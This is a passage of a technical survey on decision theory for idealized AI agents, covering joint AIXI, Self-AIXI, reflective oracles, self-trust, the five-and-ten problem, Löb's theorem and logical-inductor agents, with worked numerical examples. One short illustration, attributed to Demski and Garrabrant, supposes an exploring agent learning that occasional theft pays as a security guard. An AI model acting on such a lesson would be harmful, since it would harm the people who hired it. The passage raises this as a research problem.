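Like any SAEDT agent, joint AIXI doesn't count its planned actions as evidence about the next percept. In a footnote, Wyeth and Hutter call this arguably short-sighted and mention an alternative mixture from Hutter's 2005 book, which one can view as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance. According to an unpublished result of theirs, that mixture fails the condition that defines an environment in AIXI's sense.

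The condition is that the probability of the percepts so far must be at least as large as the total probability of their continuations, whatever the agent does next. In the two-day toxoplasmosis problem, evidence from planned actions violates this condition (own calculation). If the agent plans to pet the kitten tomorrow, a positive blood test today has probability 0.74. If it plans to leave the kitten alone, a negative test has probability 0.74. An environment in AIXI's sense must assign today's result a probability that does not depend on tomorrow's action, so it would have to assign at least 0.74 to each result, but the two probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. A designer therefore cannot implement SPEDT, the policy-evidential rule, by giving AIXI's planner a different environment of the usual kind.

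### Later work on the joint mixture

One response is to look for a universal predictor with no missing probability. Wyeth's *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026), a post that has not been peer reviewed, mixes all computable distributions into a predictor whose probabilities always add up to one. An algorithm can approximate this mixture ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is at any point. Wyeth suggests the mixture as a simpler basis for AIXI, but proves nothing about agents that use it to predict their own actions.

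Some predictors make forecasts only at certain positions. An environment is one of these, since it forecasts percepts but not actions. Chiang and Wyeth argue in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior* that the ordinary universal distribution can make only limited use of such predictors. They infer from the 2011 theorem that it cannot in general match their predictions when the history switches between predictors infinitely often, although they have not proved this separately. A version built with reflective oracles does not have this problem, because its hypotheses give the probability of each next symbol directly, so one hypothesis can predict the actions and another the percepts.

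In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), Wyeth recalls once believing that joint prediction solved the problem of placing AIXI inside its environment, but now calls its ordinary form "a worse theory of intelligence". With reflective oracles, however, joint prediction and separate prediction of actions and percepts assign histories the same probabilities up to a constant factor. Wyeth describes the remaining difference as an inductive bias. An agent that starts with separate hypotheses can approximately learn that its actions and its environment are linked, and one that starts with joint hypotheses can learn that they are not.

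## Agents that predict their own later choices

Joint AIXI assigns probabilities to its own future actions but ignores them when it plans. It assumes that at every later step it will take the best action, even if its model predicts another. An agent could instead choose only its current action and predict its later ones, as it predicts its percepts. Such an agent can plan around mistakes it expects to make, but it can also predict that it will choose worse than it actually would, and may never discover that this prediction was wrong.

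### Planning later actions or forecasting them

Let P be the agent's distribution over histories. A planner that follows SAEDT values an action a after a history h at

V(ha) = Σₑ P(e | ha) × [u(e) + maxₐ′ V(haea′)]

A one-step planner replaces the maximum with an average over the actions it expects to take:

V(ha) = Σₑ P(e | ha) × [u(e) + Σₐ′ P(a′ | hae) × V(haea′)]

Both agents take the action with the highest value. Repeatedly substituting the second formula into itself until the last step gives the expected total utility given h and a. The one-step planner therefore applies Jeffrey's rule to its current action and treats its later actions as uncertain. Wyeth calls this "action evidential decision theory", without the word "sequential", and finds it more natural for an agent that is uncertain about its future actions.

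The doctor problem shows one advantage of a one-step planner. SAEDT overvalued staying away because it combined today's forecast with beliefs the agent would hold only later. A one-step planner uses a single set of probabilities. It expects to be infected with probability 0.5 and to pet a kitten with probability 0.18, so it values staying away at −5 + 0.18 = −4.82 and sees the doctor (own calculation). But the 0.18 comes from the model, which slightly mispredicts the agent's behavior. The agent would leave a kitten alone if it met one.

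### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, a universal agent built on one-step planning. The motivation came from programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which learn to play games by searching through possible continuations and then training a neural network to predict the moves that the search selects. The network stores the results of the search, so the program does not have to start over at each move. This works well, but there was little theory to explain when it leads to optimal play. Self-AIXI is the extreme case, in which prediction replaces the search entirely.

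Self-AIXI keeps two separate mixtures. One, ξ, averages over possible environments, as AIXI's does. The other, ζ, averages over policies that the agent might be following. Percepts change the weights of the environments and actions change the weights of the policies. With a discount factor γ for each step, the agent values an action at

V(ha) = Σₑ ξ(e | ha) × [u(e) + γ Σₐ′ ζ(a′ | hae) × V(haea′)]

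and takes the action with the highest value. That action is at least as good as what ζ predicted. It then becomes part of the history, so ζ can learn that the agent tends to improve on its predicted behaviour, and can begin to predict the improvements too.

Because the two mixtures are separate, an action initially provides no evidence about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes Self-AIXI less general than joint AIXI. Self-AIXI reasons evidentially only about its later actions, so in the one-shot toxoplasmosis problem it would pet the kitten if its environment hypotheses were simply "infected" and "healthy" (own observation).

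Even that depends on whether the agent updates its policy weights on the action under consideration. One formula in the Self-AIXI paper uses the weights from before the action. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that this would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal agent. They think the formula is probably a mistake, since it conflicts with the rest of the Self-AIXI paper, and they update the weights on the action.

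Catt and colleagues claim that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. They assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, so its predictions of its own actions converge on what it actually does. No single action is then worth much more than the predicted behaviour, because the agent always takes the best single action and has learned to predict that it will. Finally, they argue that a policy must be nearly optimal if no single change can improve it by much.

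That last step needs another assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being sensible off-policy. An agent's shortfall at a history is the difference between the best achievable value and the value of its predicted behaviour. They assume that the agent's expected shortfall after the worst action it might take next is at most (1 + α) times its expected shortfall after the action it does take, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. They conjecture that this holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic cases. To compare Self-AIXI's performance with AIXI's in the true environment, they also assume that Self-AIXI learns to predict what would happen if it switched to AIXI's policy.

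"Self-Predictive Universal AI" reports tests of approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two. These results are encouraging for self-prediction as a method, but they don't show whether the paper's assumptions hold for the ideal agent. The paper gives no example of an interesting class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy.

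### How an agent can be among its own hypotheses

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* why the ordinary universal distribution cannot predict itself. The predictor has to work out what each program on its list would print next, but some programs run forever without printing anything. It therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that identifies which programs stop. A halting oracle works only for ordinary programs, so the list can't include programs that use an oracle, such as the predictor itself.

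A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Each question specifies a program, an input, a possible output and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the program gives that output on that input with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a familiar paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will print A with probability above one half, then prints B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be false. But the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. The program then prints A with probability exactly one half, and either answer is allowed. Wyeth and colleagues note that every reflective oracle has to answer this program with a fair coin toss.

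The oracle can also handle programs that may never stop. If a program prints A with probability 0.3, prints B with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle answers as if A had some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and B had the rest (own example). The probabilities add up to one, which avoids the gap behind joint AIXI's learning failure. A program can find these probabilities by asking the oracle questions that repeatedly halve the range in which they lie. Ten questions narrow the range to less than a thousandth.

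An agent's policy can now be a program of the same kind as its hypotheses. The mixture of all such programs is itself a program with access to the oracle, so the agent can estimate the value of each action as closely as it likes. It must then choose the action with the larger value, though it knows both values only approximately. Suppose jumping is worth 0.7 and staying 0.5. The agent can write a program that prints "jump" with probability 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.6 and ask the oracle whether that probability exceeds one half (own example). The probability exceeds one half only if jumping is better, so the agent can use the oracle's answer to choose. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. This procedure is also a program with access to the oracle, so it already appears on the agent's list of policies.

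Wyeth and colleagues prove in this way that Self-AIXI's policy can belong to the class of policies the agent considers. Catt and colleagues had assumed this but had no example of it. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the agent is sensible off-policy, and say that nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments.

Reflective oracles exist, and some are computable in the limit: an algorithm can produce answers that eventually stop changing, although one cannot tell when they have. The construction still assumes unlimited computing power. Agents that use it to predict one another must also share the same oracle, a requirement that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They see less difficulty when a single agent uses one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment.

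### Self-reflective AIXI

In July 2025, Wyeth combined one-step planning with a reflective-oracle version of the universal distribution, which predicts actions and percepts together. Call this distribution R. The resulting agent, self-reflective AIXI, takes the action with the highest value of

V(ha) = E_R[discounted utility from now on | ha]

where E_R is the expected value under R. Since the agent's own policy is one of the programs in the mixture, the classic convergence theorem applies: if the environment is also on the list, R learns to predict both the percepts and the agent's actions. Ordinary joint AIXI has no such guarantee. R also gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent can condition on any action, even one that it is almost certain it will not take.

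The agent has one mixture where Self-AIXI has two, but with reflective oracles their beliefs agree up to a constant factor. In Wyeth's proof, ψ is the mixture of all environments that use the oracle, and ζ is the mixture of all policies that use it. A program that takes its actions from ζ and its percepts from ψ is one of the programs in R, so R gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ψ and ζ together give it.

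The comparison also works in the other direction. R's forecasts of percepts given the history and the action form an environment, which is one of the environments in ψ. Its forecasts of actions form a policy, which is one of the policies in ζ. If these have initial weights w and ω, then for every history h

ψ(percepts in h, given the actions) × ζ(actions in h, given the percepts) ≥ w × ω × R(h)

Together, the two bounds give the constant factor. The argument depends on the oracle, which makes R's conditional forecasts available as standalone programs.

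Even with a constant-factor bound, the two agents can choose differently. If w and ω are each 1/100, a history may be 10,000 times as probable under R as under the separate mixtures. That factor is negligible when spread over a million steps, but all of it could fall on one forecast (own observation). The gap between the separate and joint forecasts in the lever example is well within the bound. Both agents might learn the truth about actions they often take but still disagree about actions they have never tried.

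### Sink or swim

Wyeth credits the next example to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent would like to move from one island to another. It could easily swim across, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The agent would much rather stay where it is than drown.

To put numbers on it, let staying be worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0 (own figures). A policy planner works backwards. In the water it would choose 1 over 0, so jumping is worth 1 and it jumps. A one-step planner that expects to swim with probability q values jumping at

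q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

so it jumps only if q exceeds 0.5. At q = 0.4 it stays and gives up half a unit of utility. Its low opinion of itself is false, because if it ever found itself in the water it would compare 1 with 0 and swim.

Experience does not correct the error as long as the agent stays on the island. The hypotheses "I stay, but would swim if I jumped" and "I stay, but would sink if I jumped" predict the same history, so their relative weights never change (own observation). A grain of truth is therefore not enough to fix this. The agent's real policy may be among its hypotheses and gain weight against those that predict jumping, but hypotheses that predict staying and are wrong about what happens in the water survive too.

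How much the agent distrusts itself can depend on whether it counts the jump as evidence. Suppose it gives weight 0.4 to a policy that jumps with probability 0.9 and then swims, and weight 0.6 to one that jumps with probability 0.1 and then sinks (own example). Without updating on the jump, q is 0.4 and the agent stays. With updating, q is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86

and it jumps. Here the evidential version of Self-AIXI succeeds where the causal version, the one in the paper's formula, does not. An agent that jumps has learned that it is probably the kind of agent that swims.

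The example also tests the assumption of being sensible off-policy. Suppose that the reward is 0.5 for a day on the home island, 1 for a day on the other island and 0 for the day of the jump, and that γ is 0.9 (own calculation). With values scaled so that a reward of 1 every day forever is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and crossing is worth 0.9. An agent that expects to stay therefore has a shortfall of 0.4. In the water its shortfall would be 1 − q. The assumption requires 1 − q to be less than 0.4/0.9 = 0.444, so q must be greater than 0.556. But jumping is worth 0.9q, which exceeds 0.5 for exactly these values of q. The assumption therefore fails whenever the agent stays, which supports Wyeth's complaint that it essentially assumes the conclusion.

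### When distrust is justified

A policy planner does well in that example because it is right to trust itself. In another example, which Wyeth attributes to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it take actions it did not choose. A policy planner assumes that it will act correctly once inside, so it goes back in after each accident.

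Suppose the robot gets 1 for cleaning a contaminated room, 0.5 for keeping out and 0 for an accident, and carries out its intended action with probability 0.3 (own example). The planner always enters and averages 0.3. A one-step planner that has learned this probability keeps out and gets 0.5. The payoffs are the same as for the islands, so one table covers both cases.

| Situation | Real chance of the right later action | Agent's forecast | Policy planner gets | One-step planner gets |
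|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer that distrusts itself | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Swimmer that trusts itself | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot that has not yet learned | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Robot that has learned | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The planner's mistake depends on which action its history records (own observation). If the history records what the robot actually did, the planner can correctly predict that driving into a wall causes damage, but it still assumes that it will not drive into the wall. If the history records what the robot meant to do, the damage appears to be the environment's response to trying to clean the room, which an ordinary planner can learn to expect. Wyeth and Hutter's "hardened AIXI" uses the second approach. At every step, it recomputes what it would have chosen in the past and attributes any difference from its actual actions to the environment.

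Self-reflective AIXI does not need this repair. Wyeth considers an environment, a policy and a corruption process that are all on the agent's list, and assumes that the corruption gives every action at least some fixed positive probability. The agent's value estimates then converge to the true values for its policy as altered by the radiation. In rooms where the agent has no control over its actions, its choice makes no difference. In rooms where the radiation only occasionally replaces the chosen action with a random one, the agent learns to choose the best action, taking these replacements into account.

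Self-reflective AIXI does less well if the corruption always swaps two actions. If the robot wants the result of turning left, it chooses left, even though it has learned that it always turns right in that room, because its model describes the actions that occur and not the commands that cause them. Hardened AIXI could learn to choose right instead. Wyeth thinks self-reflective AIXI's choice is fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should specify which action the agent wants to take if it has control.

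The argument relies heavily on the assumption that every action sometimes happens. Wyeth admits that this assumption makes the agent explore without having to choose to. For example, an agent that sometimes acts by accident would eventually fall into the water and discover that it can swim.

### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth also tried to show that a one-step planner behaves nearly optimally if it trusts itself enough. The theorem concerns a deterministic environment ψ. Let π be the agent's actual policy, and suppose that for some small δ the agent's distribution satisfies

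R(h) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the probability of h when π acts in ψ)

for every history h. In effect, the agent gives weight at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that the world is ψ and that it will go on acting as it does. The theorem states that for any ε above zero, one can choose δ small enough that π comes within ε of the best possible value in ψ.

Wyeth hoped that nearly complete self-knowledge would lead to nearly optimal behaviour, and there is a good reason to expect something of this kind. If the agent knew what it would do after every possible history, each of its actions would be the best one given its later actions. In a problem with a last step, the last action would then be optimal, so the one before it would be too, and so on back to the first. Discounting extends the argument to problems that never end.

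Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The gap is in the first lemma, which is meant to prove that the agent does not seriously underrate any action. The proof replaces the value of the agent's later behaviour with the maximum over its later actions, and repeats this until the remaining utility is negligible. This replacement is valid only if the agent correctly values the actions it does not take, but it may value them far too low.

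The islands provide a counterexample (own calculation). Give the agent three hypotheses with the correct environment, which differ only in what they say about its policy:

- It follows its actual policy, whatever that is (weight 0.99).
- It jumps and sinks (weight 0.009).
- It jumps and swims (weight 0.001).

Suppose the agent's actual policy is to stay on the island, and to swim if it ever finds itself in the water. Jumping would refute the main hypothesis. Under the other two hypotheses, the probability of swimming conditional on jumping is 0.001/0.010 = 0.1, so jumping has an expected value of 0.1 and the agent stays, as we supposed. The agent gives weight 0.99 to its true policy and still falls short of the best value by one half. No choice of δ is small enough to prevent this, because the expected value of jumping depends only on the ratio of the two small weights, which would not change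 if both were divided by a million.

Now suppose that its actual policy is to jump and swim. The probability of swimming after a jump is then 0.991, so jumping is worth 0.991 and the agent jumps. The same weights therefore support both policies. There is also a third solution, in which the agent is indifferent and jumps about 0.8% of the time. The oracle determines which of the three solutions occurs. Wyeth suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might restore the theorem. In this example, such an oracle would have to select the solution in which the agent jumps and swims.

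An agent can match a policy without being disposed to follow it, as with SPEDT in the doctor problem. An agent that stays on its island matches its own policy, but this doesn't show what it would do in the water. The backwards argument requires knowing the agent's whole disposition, including what it would do in situations it never reaches.

The result also depends on whether the agent updates on the action it is considering. In the paper's formula for Self-AIXI, it does not, so the main hypothesis keeps its weight of 0.99 when the agent considers jumping. Since the agent's true policy would swim, jumping is worth 0.991 even if the agent was going to stay, so only the solution in which it jumps is consistent (own calculation). Here the causal version does better than the evidential one, the reverse of the earlier case.

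This does not repair the theorem in general. Suppose the agent first reaches shallow water, where it can turn back for 0.3 or swim on into deep water, where it must choose between swimming and sinking. Suppose also that both small hypotheses predict that it swims on from the shallows. If the agent's policy is to stay at home, then reaching the shallows refutes its main hypothesis, and it expects to survive the deep water with probability 0.1, so it turns back. On the island, it correctly predicts that it would turn back, so jumping is worth about 0.3 and even the causal version stays (own example). Its distrust now rests on a mistake about what it would do in deep water, although it correctly predicts its choice in the shallows.

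In May 2026 the post still had the notice that the theorem was broken, and it had no corrected proof. Wyeth also found it clumsy to create self-trust by adjusting the initial weights, and would prefer to give the agent such knowledge as logical statements.

### Random exploration

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair the convergence result for Self-AIXI by adding a small amount of random exploration to the agent. This replaces the assumptions of Catt and colleagues, which Kim and Lee call unjustified. Their agent takes the action it values most with probability 1 − τ and otherwise chooses uniformly at random among all its actions. If its hypotheses include its own policy and the true environment, its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value, where the permitted ε depends on τ. Reflective oracles can again satisfy the condition on its hypotheses.

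Exploration works because it gives every short deviation some chance of actually occurring. With two actions and τ = 0.02, each action has probability at least 0.01, so any particular sequence of three actions has probability at least one in a million (own example). As the agent's forecasts of its own history converge, their errors eventually become small even compared with one in a million, so the forecasts for that sequence must also be accurate. Discounting makes very long deviations unimportant, so the agent only needs accurate forecasts for short ones. Kim and Lee bound the total loss by adding up the possible losses at each step, without assuming that the agent is sensible off-policy.

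If the islands problem is repeated, and an agent that drowns starts again at home, this agent soon loses its distrust. It jumps by accident in about one trial in a hundred. Suppose it starts with weight 0.4 on the hypothesis that it swims with probability 0.99, and weight 0.6 on the hypothesis that it swims with probability 0.01. One successful crossing raises the weight on the first hypothesis to 0.985, and from then on the agent jumps by choice (own calculation).

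Kim and Lee developed the method for their own agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action, assuming it keeps behaving as it does, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They prove that it too comes within ε of the best value. But AIQI can choose badly if it learns from a history that another policy produced, because it then values each action by how well that policy would have followed it up. For example, an agent that could swim well would avoid the water if it had learned only from the records of agents that sank. AIXI can learn from such a history wherever any policy could, because it plans its own later actions.

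Because the agent never stops exploring, it can eventually die by accident. Suppose there is deep water on every side and drowning is permanent. If the agent jumps in by accident with probability 0.01 a day and then sinks by accident with probability 0.01, it drowns after about 10,000 days on average (own calculation). It is still nearly optimal by the theorem's standard, which compares it with the best policy available from its present situation. Once it has drowned, no available policy does better. Catt and colleagues avoided this standard for their own theorem partly for that reason. They cite earlier work showing that agents that satisfy the strongest forms of asymptotic optimality are certain to die. Kim and Lee cite a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can meet their standard when ε is below 1/4.

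## The five-and-ten problem: valuing an action one expects not to take

The agent that stayed on its island was wrong about what it would do later. An agent with only one choice to make can fail in the same way if it is wrong about the action it is considering. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, gives a simple example. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. But if it is nearly sure that it will take the $5, it has little basis for estimating what taking the $10 would bring, and its estimate may be absurdly low. If the estimate is below $5, the agent takes the $5, as it expected.

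### An estimate that confirms itself

Suppose first that the agent is certain it will take the $5. The probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is the probability of both events divided by the probability of taking the $10. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined. The agent's choice then depends on how its program handles undefined values. If the program treats them as zero, the agent takes the $5, as it expected. If the program treats them as very large, the agent takes the $10, and its certainty was mistaken (own observation).

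An agent that is certain it will take the $10 can believe anything about taking the $5 without harm. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who thinks they would "have to be blind" to take the $5. The prediction is absurd, but the person still takes the $10.

Near-certainty makes the ratio defined but does not make it accurate. Suppose the agent faces the choice repeatedly and has three hypotheses (own example):

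- It always takes the $5 (weight 0.98).
- It takes the $10 in 1% of rounds and gets $10 when it does (weight 0.004).
- It takes the $10 in 1% of rounds and gets nothing when it does (weight 0.016).

The probability of taking the $10 is 0.0002. Given that the agent takes it, getting nothing is four times as likely as getting $10, so the expected value of taking the $10 is only $2, and the agent takes the $5. After 1,000 rounds, the probability of taking the $10 has fallen to about nine in a billion, but the expected value of taking it is still $2, because each round lowers the last two weights by the same factor. The agent predicts its own history almost perfectly and never sees evidence of its mistake.

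An agent that was certain of getting whichever bill it took would not make this mistake, provided it gave taking the $10 a probability above zero (own observation). But a little doubt about getting the bill it takes can cause the mistake if that doubt falls mainly on histories in which the agent takes the $10. In an informal version on the LessWrong wiki page *5-and-10*, the doubt is instead about which sum is larger. The agent knows that it always takes the larger sum, supposes that it takes the $5, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and takes the $5.

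### When the better action suggests a malfunction

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to choose badly and would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so the best action looks worse to the agent than it is.

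Suppose that one agent in 1,000 has a fault that costs it $20 whatever it does (own example). A faulty agent takes each bill with probability one half. The table shows how the values depend on what healthy agents do.

| Probability that a healthy agent takes the $10 | Probability of a fault, given the $10 | Value of the $10 | Value of the $5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.83 | −6.67 | 4.99 | $5 |
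| 0.01 | 0.05 | 9.05 | 4.99 | $10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 9.99 | −11.67 | $10 |

The choice changes when healthy agents take the $10 about 0.15% of the time. Below that rate, taking the $10 is a bad sign, so healthy agents keep avoiding it. In the last row, taking the $5 is the bad sign.

This has the form of the toxoplasmosis problem, with the fault as the hidden state. But the parasite made its hosts fond of cats, whereas the fault doesn't make the agent prefer the $10. Taking the $10 suggests a fault only because healthy agents avoid it, and they avoid it because it suggests a fault. In a similar example, Demski and Garrabrant's agent always goes left because it would go right only if it were damaged. They say that if the agent goes left because of this reasoning, something has gone wrong. Soares and Fallenstein blame the conditional probability because it includes correlations about what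 could in fact cause the action, which they consider irrelevant to what would happen if the agent took it.

A causal agent would keep the probability of a fault at 0.001, value the $10 at $9.98 and take it. But the causal rule does not settle the earlier example, because 98% of the weight there is on a hypothesis under which the agent never takes the $10. Someone would have to specify what the agent would get by taking it under that hypothesis (own observation).

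### A proof that makes itself true

The loop can also arise for an agent that reasons by proof and knows exactly how the world works. Demski and Garrabrant give such an agent its own source code and that of its environment, which pays out whichever sum the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10.

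Surprisingly, the search succeeds if given enough time. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes the 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's proof system can verify this argument. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. So the proof exists, and the agent takes the 5.

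This theorem concerns one agent, which takes the 10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one that gives the payoffs of both actions. It takes the 10 here, because the correct payoffs have a very short proof. But rewriting the environment so that it behaves identically but is harder to predict can make the misleading proof shorter than the correct one.

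The standard repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take one action takes the other. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant says that an agent with this rule will, given enough time, prove the correct payoff for each bill. He warns that the rule was designed for systems that accept every consequence of what they have proved. A system that doesn't might prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the 5", and so complete the loop without triggering the rule.

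### Positive probabilities and priors that never reach zero

The simplest way to avoid 0/0 is to require a positive probability for every action, as action-positivity does for the three sequential theories. However, the agent with three hypotheses meets this requirement and still takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant likewise argue that adding uncertainty about hardware failures does not solve the problem, since a failure is not usually what one wants to imagine when considering a different action. Uncertainty about which problem the agent faces does not help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%.

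One reader of the 2018 post suggested infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The agent could then always calculate the ratio without ever having to take the worse action. Garrabrant replied that this is like giving the agent private random bits and promising that they affect nothing else. Conditioning on such bits amounts to changing the action from outside, so the remedy works by turning the evidential agent into a causal one.

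A prior that never assigns an action zero probability, like self-reflective AIXI's, also avoids 0/0. Wyeth notes that this holds even if the agent reads its own source code and becomes practically certain of its decisions, but leaves open what happens when learning drives an action's probability very close to zero. A universal prior should at least favour the rule "you get the bill you take" over the same rule with an exception for the $10, because the exception adds complexity. The agent would then start with better odds than in the example, but the prior might not help in harder problems, where the true rule may not be the simplest (own observation).

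### Evidential agents built on logical induction

An agent that knows its own program could in principle work out what it will do, but it may not have time. Garrabrant and others developed logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, including statements about what a program will output. It works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The system qualifies as a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

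Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, builds an evidential agent on such a market. In each round, the agent compares its expected utility conditional on taking each bill and takes the one with the higher value. The 5 has utility 0.5 and the 10 has utility 1. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent takes the 5 forever instead of learning to take the 10.

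In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the money. It uses conditional bets, which are void if their condition fails, to hold the expected utility of taking the 5 at about 0.5 and that of taking the 10 at about 0, so the agent takes the 5. The bets about the 5 are accurate and the bets about the 10 are void, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat this in the next round. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much. Garrabrant only sketches the proof, and the argument shows that some logical inductors fail, not that a typical one does.

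A reader asked whether one could ruin this trader by making the market give each action at least some small probability. Sam Eisenstat replied that the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, and that giving this action some probability is not enough. He also says that, in this version of the problem, the agent takes the 10 if the market respects the rules of propositional logic and gives probability one to whatever has already been proved. But this fix is not available in the problems Garrabrant's agent was meant for, where the agent cannot prove what each action yields and has to generalise from experience.

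Eisenstat was asked whether the rich trader was typical of the difficulty. He said that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often resort to something like worst-case analysis. He expects the problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but says that whether they do is a difficult question.

### Forced exploration

If the trader has to lose money for the agent to learn, the agent must sometimes take the 10. Garrabrant therefore adds a rule that the agent takes any action whose market probability falls below a small number ε. The market cannot predict these exceptions, because the rule would not apply if the market assigned the action a higher probability. With this rule, the agent takes the 5 in at most about a fraction ε of rounds in the long run, though strictly Garrabrant's bound is on the lower density, so the fraction may sometimes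 be higher.

In the example with three hypotheses, taking the $10 once and getting $10 would rule out the other two hypotheses. If the agent then kept exploring in 1% of rounds, it would average $9.95 (own calculation). Garrabrant considers an agent that almost never explores. To avoid permanent mistakes, it simulates other worlds in which its random bits came out differently, and learns from what happens there. This works only if the rest of the environment does not also learn from those worlds. Otherwise the environment might reward or punish the agent in one world for what it does in another.

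An action taken unpredictably can also have different results from the same action taken as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal. If the agent steals only occasionally, through random exploration, it might benefit, since the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think a single theft deserves punishment. The agent could learn from this that stealing is beneficial, but nobody would hire an agent that stole deliberately.

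That story is only an illustration, but Garrabrant has a version with a formula. The agent still chooses between 5 and 10, and now also gains from being expected to take the 5:

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000

Here A is the number the agent takes and P is the market's probability. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with the agent's own beliefs as the predictor. The table gives the utilities for an agent that habitually takes one number 99% of the time (own calculation).

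| | Habit of taking the 5 | Habit of taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 5 this time | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Take the 10 this time | 0.109 | 0.011 |

Taking the 10 is better by 0.005 under either habit, so exploration teaches the agent to take the 10. It ends up with 0.011 when it could have had 0.104. Because the agent can consult P before it acts, it is like someone who has looked into Newcomb's opaque box (own observation). It has correctly learned the value of departing from its habit once, but has no estimate of the value of having a different habit.

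A predictor that could foresee exploration would remove this failure, because it would reward the agent even for taking the 5 as exploration. Garrabrant then adds a random bit that the agent sees and this stronger predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gains 0.1 for being expected to take the 5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the 5 on 0 and the 10 on 1, for an average of 0.0575. The agent instead takes the 10 every time and averages 0.01 (own calculation), because on 0 it gains nothing from the prediction, and on 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. An updateless agent would follow the best policy, but Garrabrant says that nobody knows how to build one on a logical inductor, which has no fixed prior to return to.

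### Testing promises by acting on them

The rich trader could keep the agent from taking the 10 because the trader never had to pay for its claim about the 10. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines a learner that does not need such claims. The learner faces a sequence of decision problems. In each one, it picks an option, estimates that option's reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of hypotheses, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory does not use the rewards of options the learner does not take.

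The learner must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising a higher reward than the learner estimates, the learner must have grounds for rejecting it. To get those grounds, it has to follow the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds and add up the actual rewards minus the promised ones. If it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, this total must fall without limit over the rounds in which it does so.

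In the five-and-ten problem with rewards of 0.5 and 1 (own application), a learner that always takes the $5 and expects 0.5 rejects the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" in every round. It has to test this hypothesis, and each test yields exactly the predicted reward. The total shortfall therefore stays at zero, so the learner may reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some round on, its estimate must be 1. Since it may not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, so it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. If some option guarantees at least a certain reward whenever the learner takes it, and one can efficiently identify the option and calculate the guarantee, then in the long run the learner averages at least that much.

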